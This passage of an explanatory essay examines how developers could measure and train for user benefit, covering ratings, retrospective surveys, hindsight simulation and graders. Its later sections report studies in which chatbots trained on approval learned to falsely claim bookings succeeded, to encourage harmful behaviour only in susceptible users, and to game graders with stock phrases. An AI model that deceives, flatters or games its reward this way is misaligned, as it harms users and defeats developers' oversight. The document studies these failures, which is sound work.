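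A delay might be a reasonable compromise. Ruth could decide in January that any change to the coach takes effect the next morning. She would keep the final say, but she couldn't undo the arrangement on one bad evening. A delay makes sense for reminders about lunch, but anything that distresses her should stop at once.

An instruction may be useful even if she can cancel it immediately. A policy expert told van Melle and colleagues that, for some patients, just having a self-binding directive was enough to keep them in voluntary treatment. This is only one person's account, but it describes how an earlier decision could influence a later one without overruling it.

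### Choosing the wrong judge

Ruth's mistake could also have been the choice she made in January. She may have chosen the coach because she felt guilty at New Year, or because a worried niece was sitting beside her. Critics of self-binding directives likewise worry about undue influence on patients. Dana might make the opposite choice and use a concierge for everything, which her counsellor would probably call a mistake. But someone would have to judge whether a user had picked the right judge, and the user can't authorize an endless series of judges.

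This problem affects the coach's accuracy more than its authority. People can give a friend or a doctor valid permission to challenge them even if they have chosen badly, but that permission doesn't make the advice good. If the coach talks Ruth into a month of lunches and she hates every one, she has had a miserable month, even though the coach has not treated her paternalistically.

The user can correct such a mistake if the arrangement can be revised. One of the Dutch patients learned from each episode of illness and added details to the directive, such as which medicines were acceptable. After her month of lunches, Ruth could tell the coach to stop suggesting group meals and to help her invite one old friend to tea instead.

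## Turning each judgment into a measurement and a training signal

Ruth could correct her coach because she remembered the lunches and knew what she had disliked about them. A company that trains one assistant for millions of people has to work from records. Even if everyone agreed on who should judge a user's benefit, the company could use that person's judgment only if it could collect it.

A usable measure has to pass five tests. It must be observable, and it must be available while developers can still act on it. It must cover the people an assistant has harmed, who may be the hardest to reach. Collecting it must not intrude on people's privacy more than they would accept. It must also still indicate benefit after developers have trained a system to score well on it. Many measures fail this last test because a measure usually gets worse once people aim at it, a pattern economists call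 Goodhart's law.

### Ratings and reactions

Developers get ratings immediately, but most users never give one. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye. A developer can learn very little from them about how users felt about the other 99.9% of messages.

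Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted who would come back. New users whose share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. Denton and colleagues describe recommender platforms making a similar choice. When platforms noticed that clicks often diverged from people's longer-term interests, they began to optimise for "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept returning. Ruth might return every evening because the companion is good for her, or because it has become a habit.

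Different records of approval can also disagree. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models side by side. The model participants rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, only 30–39% of the time, and chance would give 25%.

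Ratings do better on privacy. Participants in the same study scored how acceptable they found different ways of learning their preferences, from 0 to 100. Methods that relied on what they chose to say or rate averaged 74, while methods that inferred their preferences from things like demographics or psychological traits averaged 53.

### Who answers a survey three months later

To collect retrospective endorsement, a company has to keep a record linking each person to an old conversation, contact that person again and get a reply. Suppose 1,000 people used an assistant and 100 of them now regret it. Some of those 100 have stopped using the service and ignore its emails, so only 10% of the group answers the survey, compared with 30% of everyone else. The company gets 10 replies from people with regrets and 270 from people without, so it measures regret at 10 in 280, or 3.6%, when the true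 figure is 10%.

The company can't detect the error from the 280 replies alone. If none of the 720 silent users had regrets, the true rate would be 1%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. The company could learn much more by choosing 72 of the silent users at random and making a real effort to reach them. On average, 9 of the 72 would have regrets, which implies about 90 among all the silent users and brings the estimate back to 10%, give or take 5 or 6 points.

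Comparing two versions of the assistant doesn't remove the problem. If a new version doubled the number of people with regrets to 200 but annoyed them so much that only 4% answered, the company would get 8 replies from people with regrets and 240 from people without. Measured regret would fall to 3.2%, so the worse version would look slightly better.

Even if everyone responded, a survey would miss harm that people haven't discovered. Results can also be out of date by the time they arrive. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so a three-month survey would often have described a version that the company had already replaced.

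### Simulating the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to avoid the delay by simulating what happens after a conversation and showing the result to the evaluator. They call this hindsight simulation, and tested it mainly on shopping advice:

1. A simulated customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see the specifications and the customer can't.
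2. The customer picks a product or buys nothing.
3. Another model, the simulator, works out what happens next, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K. It makes this prediction without relying on what the chatbot said.
4. An evaluator compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of conversation more likely.

In ordinary training, the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will go, and the chatbot can make that guess more favorable by falsely saying that the television has 8K. With simulated hindsight, the customer finds out what they bought, so the false claim brings no reward.

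Liang and colleagues scored benefit as −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the lowest price scoring highest. In one set of tests, a small Llama model trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71 despite nearly perfect ratings. The same model trained on simulated hindsight averaged +0.18.

They then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. Participants rated the chatbot straight after the conversation and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

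| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, but ratings given after the outcome did. This is good evidence that simulated consequences can make training more honest. However, nobody in the study owned the television afterwards, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would have had no reason to lower their rating.

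The results also depend on the simulator. When the small model being trained replaced the large simulator, the average benefit fell from +0.18 to +0.12, still much better than the result of training on immediate ratings. But these simulators only had to determine whether a product had a listed feature. For Dana, a simulator would have to predict how two sisters will feel about each other by summer. If it usually predicted that estrangement would end in loneliness, training would push every user towards reconciliation, including the woman whose sister steals from her. The assistant couldn't gain by persuading the simulator, but it would still learn the simulator's mistakes.

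A simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that longer hindsight brings the evaluation closer to the whole outcome, as long as later events count for less than earlier ones. If each month counts for a fraction g of the month before, following someone for N months misses at most g^(N+1) of the possible difference between two pieces of advice. With g at 0.9, stopping after three months could miss up to 66% of that difference, and stopping after two years up to 7%. Nobody has measured how much less each later month should count for Dana, but the calculation shows why three months may be enough to judge advice about a television but not advice about an estrangement.

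### Stand-ins for idealized judgment

Nobody can observe Dana's idealized judgment, so a developer has to use a substitute. The simplest is to tell people a relevant fact and ask for their judgment again, as someone could do with the letter. To test whether a model can predict the new answers, researchers could record its predictions, tell people the fact, and compare the predictions with what people say. They could also vary the wording at random to see how much of any change came from how they presented the fact.

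*Reflective dialogue.* Sometimes people have the facts but haven't worked out what they think. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps them do so. It shows a person a few varied examples of a software agent's behaviour and asks whether each is, say, respectful, and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. Once the person is satisfied with their answers, the system asks about the new example it is least sure of, using a simple measure:

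uncertainty = 1 − |chance of "respectful" − chance of "disrespectful"|

An example the model rates 50–50 scores 1, and one it is certain about scores 0. A model then uses the finished conversation as instructions for judging new cases on that person's behalf.

In one study, 21 people judged whether a figure in an apple-picking game behaved respectfully. In another, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident. The system matched their own labels 68% of the time in the first study and 65% in the second, compared with 59% and 53% for a similar system that didn't prompt reflection. Guessing would match about 50%.

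The comparison probably favoured reflection, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, so some of the extra accuracy may come from people adopting the model's views. In the car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79% accuracy, which was better than the dialogue. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to dialogues with different suggestions and have them label new cases a few weeks later. If each group's labels leaned towards the suggestions it had heard, the system would be giving people new views more than discovering the ones they already held.

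*Asking which value is wiser.* In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed having a language model interview people about a difficult case and write down their values, meaning what each person thinks is worth paying attention to. Other people then see two of these values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation would have become wiser. This could give an assistant some guidance about people like Dana without anyone listing what is good for her. But the people judging don't know her, so their answers are closer to a third-party assessment than to her own considered view. Researchers could check the judgments by finding people who have made such a change and asking whether they would go back.

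*Predicting the considered view.* The easiest substitute is a model that predicts what a user would think on reflection, without asking them. Before relying on it, a developer should test whether it can predict what users think now. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o simulated each participant, using their demographics, their description of their values and what they had said they wanted from AI. It recovered the overall ranking of the four models almost exactly. But it picked a participant's favourite only 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations, and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations instead. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

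A newer model might do better, but the design would work just as well for considered views. Researchers would first record the model's prediction for each person. They would then give that person the relevant facts, allow a week to think, and ask twice to measure the person's consistency. They should also compare the model with a rule that predicts the majority view for everyone. Relatives who predicted patients' treatment choices did no better than such a rule, and a model that couldn't beat it would have learned nothing useful about Dana in particular.

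A model that passed the test would still have predicted the views of somewhat better-informed people, not perfectly informed ones. It would also need detailed information about each user, which makes this approach the hardest to reconcile with privacy.

### Rubrics, graders and repeated scales

Experts work too slowly to judge every conversation. An AI grader can apply their scoring guide, or rubric, within seconds, but what it rewards depends heavily on how the rubric is worded.

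Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built a grader that first checks whether a user's claim deserves agreement, then rates how far the reply agreed. It would not penalise an assistant for agreeing with Dana if she was right. Its verdicts matched human ones on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

They also tested how a rubric can cause sycophancy. They searched for values that might lead an AI judge to favour flattery and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was modest even though they had picked the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. Still, a company could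 easily write "be supportive" into a rubric without intending to reward flattery.

Repeating well-being scales over months can reveal changes that neither the user nor an expert would notice in one conversation. Denton and colleagues identify three obstacles to using such evidence in development. First, diaries and panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, are hard to run at scale. Second, a change in someone's life is difficult to trace to a particular behaviour of the model. Third, the results usually arrive too late to influence the model's training.

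In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, any average effect on emotional health was probably no larger than 0.05 standard deviations. By a standard statistical calculation, a company would need about 6,300 people using each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Testing 20 versions would take about 126,000 people answering surveys for months.

The second obstacle matters most for training, because developers need to know which replies to encourage. If Ruth has 200 replies from her companion in a month and her loneliness score falls, the score doesn't show which replies helped, or whether she was less lonely because her niece came to stay. Randomly assigning users to versions shows only which version did better on average. Denton and colleagues therefore call for new ways to convert long-term evidence into training objectives, tests and limits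 on training data. They also want development to include local, qualitative findings that will never scale. Developers would have to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

### What training does to a rating

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train directly on users' approval. Simulated users talked to a chatbot built on a small Llama model and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

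Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, some users wanted to return to drugs or violence and approved of encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way, with background details suggesting they were gullible or over-dependent. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% sensible advice. This earned the most approval, because each group liked what it got. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with susceptible users, and average ratings would look excellent.

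Common precautions helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data left much of the harmful behaviour in place. When another AI model removed problematic conversations from the data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant's claim to be acting for the user's good is therefore poor evidence that it is.

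All the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common it is.

Later work has tested milder versions of the problem with real people. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would leave a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial, the version with the largest weight on hearts got 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot signed off in every message. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This would have made it less likely to ask Dana how she knew what her sister had done, which would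 have been the most useful reply.

PRISM-X reports a similar result that doesn't involve goodbyes. Training a model on people's preferences made it more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, each by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers controlled for length.

People may also fail to notice when an adviser is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. These advisers made the odds of participants choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, yet participants still rated them as helpful. The experiment shows that ratings might not reveal a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that training on ratings would produce one, because the researchers gave the advisers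 theirs.

This doesn't mean that approval is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training and found that much of the sycophancy was already there before preference training began. Preference training raised sycophancy by an average of about 4 points in four of nine comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. However, these models learned from published datasets, not from live ratings by their own users.

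People's preference for agreeable answers also varies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of people's choices between answers and measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points. When users made mistaken claims about morals and relationships, it was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer, but −2 in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compare answers in a study of differing values. The results depend on who is choosing and what question they are asked.

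*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps to reconcile these results by proving that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 20 of them flattering, and training favours the ten with the highest scores. If five of those ten flatter the user, flattery becomes more common, and if only one does, it becomes rarer. With the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, disempowering answers seem to have been about as common among the top-scoring answers as among all answers, since stronger selection barely changed their share.

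Nobody has yet shown that a widely used assistant learned to single out susceptible users, as the assistant in the 2024 simulation did. But assistants increasingly have the information they would need to do so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

### How the other measures could be gamed

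Replacing ratings with a better measure changes which kinds of cheating raise an assistant's score. If developers trained on retrospective endorsement, false promises would raise the score less, because many users would discover them. But the assistant could still score well by making people content with whatever happened, which is the danger of scoring by final preferences. It could also steer Dana away from anything that might change her mind, such as a talk with her sister. Simulated hindsight removes part of this incentive, but an assistant could learn which advice the simulator overrates and recommend it to everyone.

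An assistant rewarded for matching people's considered views could try to influence their reflection, for example by choosing which facts to mention and keeping the conversation going until the user agreed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training models on whether they convinced the user can make them more persuasive. If the reward came from a model's prediction of the user's considered view, the assistant could earn it by getting a favorable prediction, without persuading anyone.

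An assistant scored by expert rubrics or AI graders could learn to add stock phrases such as "but you know best" without changing its advice. That phrase sometimes swayed the grader of disempowering answers. Well-being scores are harder to manipulate with wording because users fill in the scales themselves, but an assistant could raise the scores by discouraging anything difficult. Someone who gives up on retraining for a better job might feel less anxious for the next three months. An objective list can also be gamed. If Ruth's companion scored a point each time she contacted a friend, it might get her to send ten messages a day to people who had stopped replying.

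### One target or a division of labour

| Test | Stated satisfaction | Retrospective endorsement | Idealized judgment | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone observe it? | Yes | Yes, if the user replies | No, only substitutes | Yes |
| Does it arrive in time? | Within seconds | After weeks or months, unless simulated | Within minutes, for some substitutes | Within seconds from a grader, months from repeated scales |
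| Does it cover the people harmed? | Poorly, since few users rate and some never notice | Poorly, if unhappy users leave | Predictions cover everyone but are often wrong about individuals | Graders cover every conversation, but scales lose dropouts |
| Does it respect privacy? | Mostly | It needs later contact and a link to the conversation | Predictions need a detailed profile | Someone else reads the conversation or surveys the user |
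| Does it survive training? | Badly, because flattery raises it | Better against lies than against manufactured contentment | Untested, but an assistant could steer the reflection | Partly, until the system learns the grader's habits |

Since every column has a serious weakness, a developer might combine the measures into one weighted score. This is simple and makes the trade-offs explicit, but a large enough gain on one measure can outweigh a loss on another, as when a gain in hearts outweighed a loss in helpfulness in Meta's trial. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a safer rule that rewards hearts only when helpfulness is already high.

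Alternatively, each measure could serve a different purpose. Training needs fast signals about particular replies. These could be ratings where users can check the result themselves, and a grader's scores for conduct visible in the transcript, such as making false claims or ignoring the other side of a quarrel. Audits would use slower evidence from surveying a random sample of users months later and repeating well-being scales. The company would keep these results out of training so that no system learned to raise them directly. Alarms would flag rare, severe problems. Because most alarms about rare problems are false, an alarm would prompt a question or a human review but wouldn't overrule the user.

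In Dana's case, training would reward the assistant for asking how she knew that her sister had talked. An audit would measure how a sample of people with family quarrels were doing by summer. An alarm would go off if she seemed to be in danger.

This arrangement still relies on third parties in training, because somebody has to write the standard of conduct. But people usually agree more easily on whether a reply made a false claim than on whether Dana should see her sister. Mistakes in the standard should also show up in the audits, as long as the audits use different evidence.

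Audits can also become less reliable when a company uses them to choose which version to release. If it audits 20 equally good versions and releases the top scorer, chance alone will make the winner look, on average, almost two standard errors better than it is. Repeated selection can also favour versions that happen to exploit a flaw in the survey, even if the company never trains on the survey answers. The company should test the winner again on new users and change some of the questions from time to time.

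An audit also has to be able to stop a release. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. After the update, the company promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and trials with users looked good.

That promise is hardest to keep when the measures disagree. Suppose 85% of users are glad of a new companion after three months, but they see their friends less than users of the old one do. The audit can't determine which result matters more. If the company waits for the results before deciding what would stop the launch, it will be tempted to favor the result it prefers.
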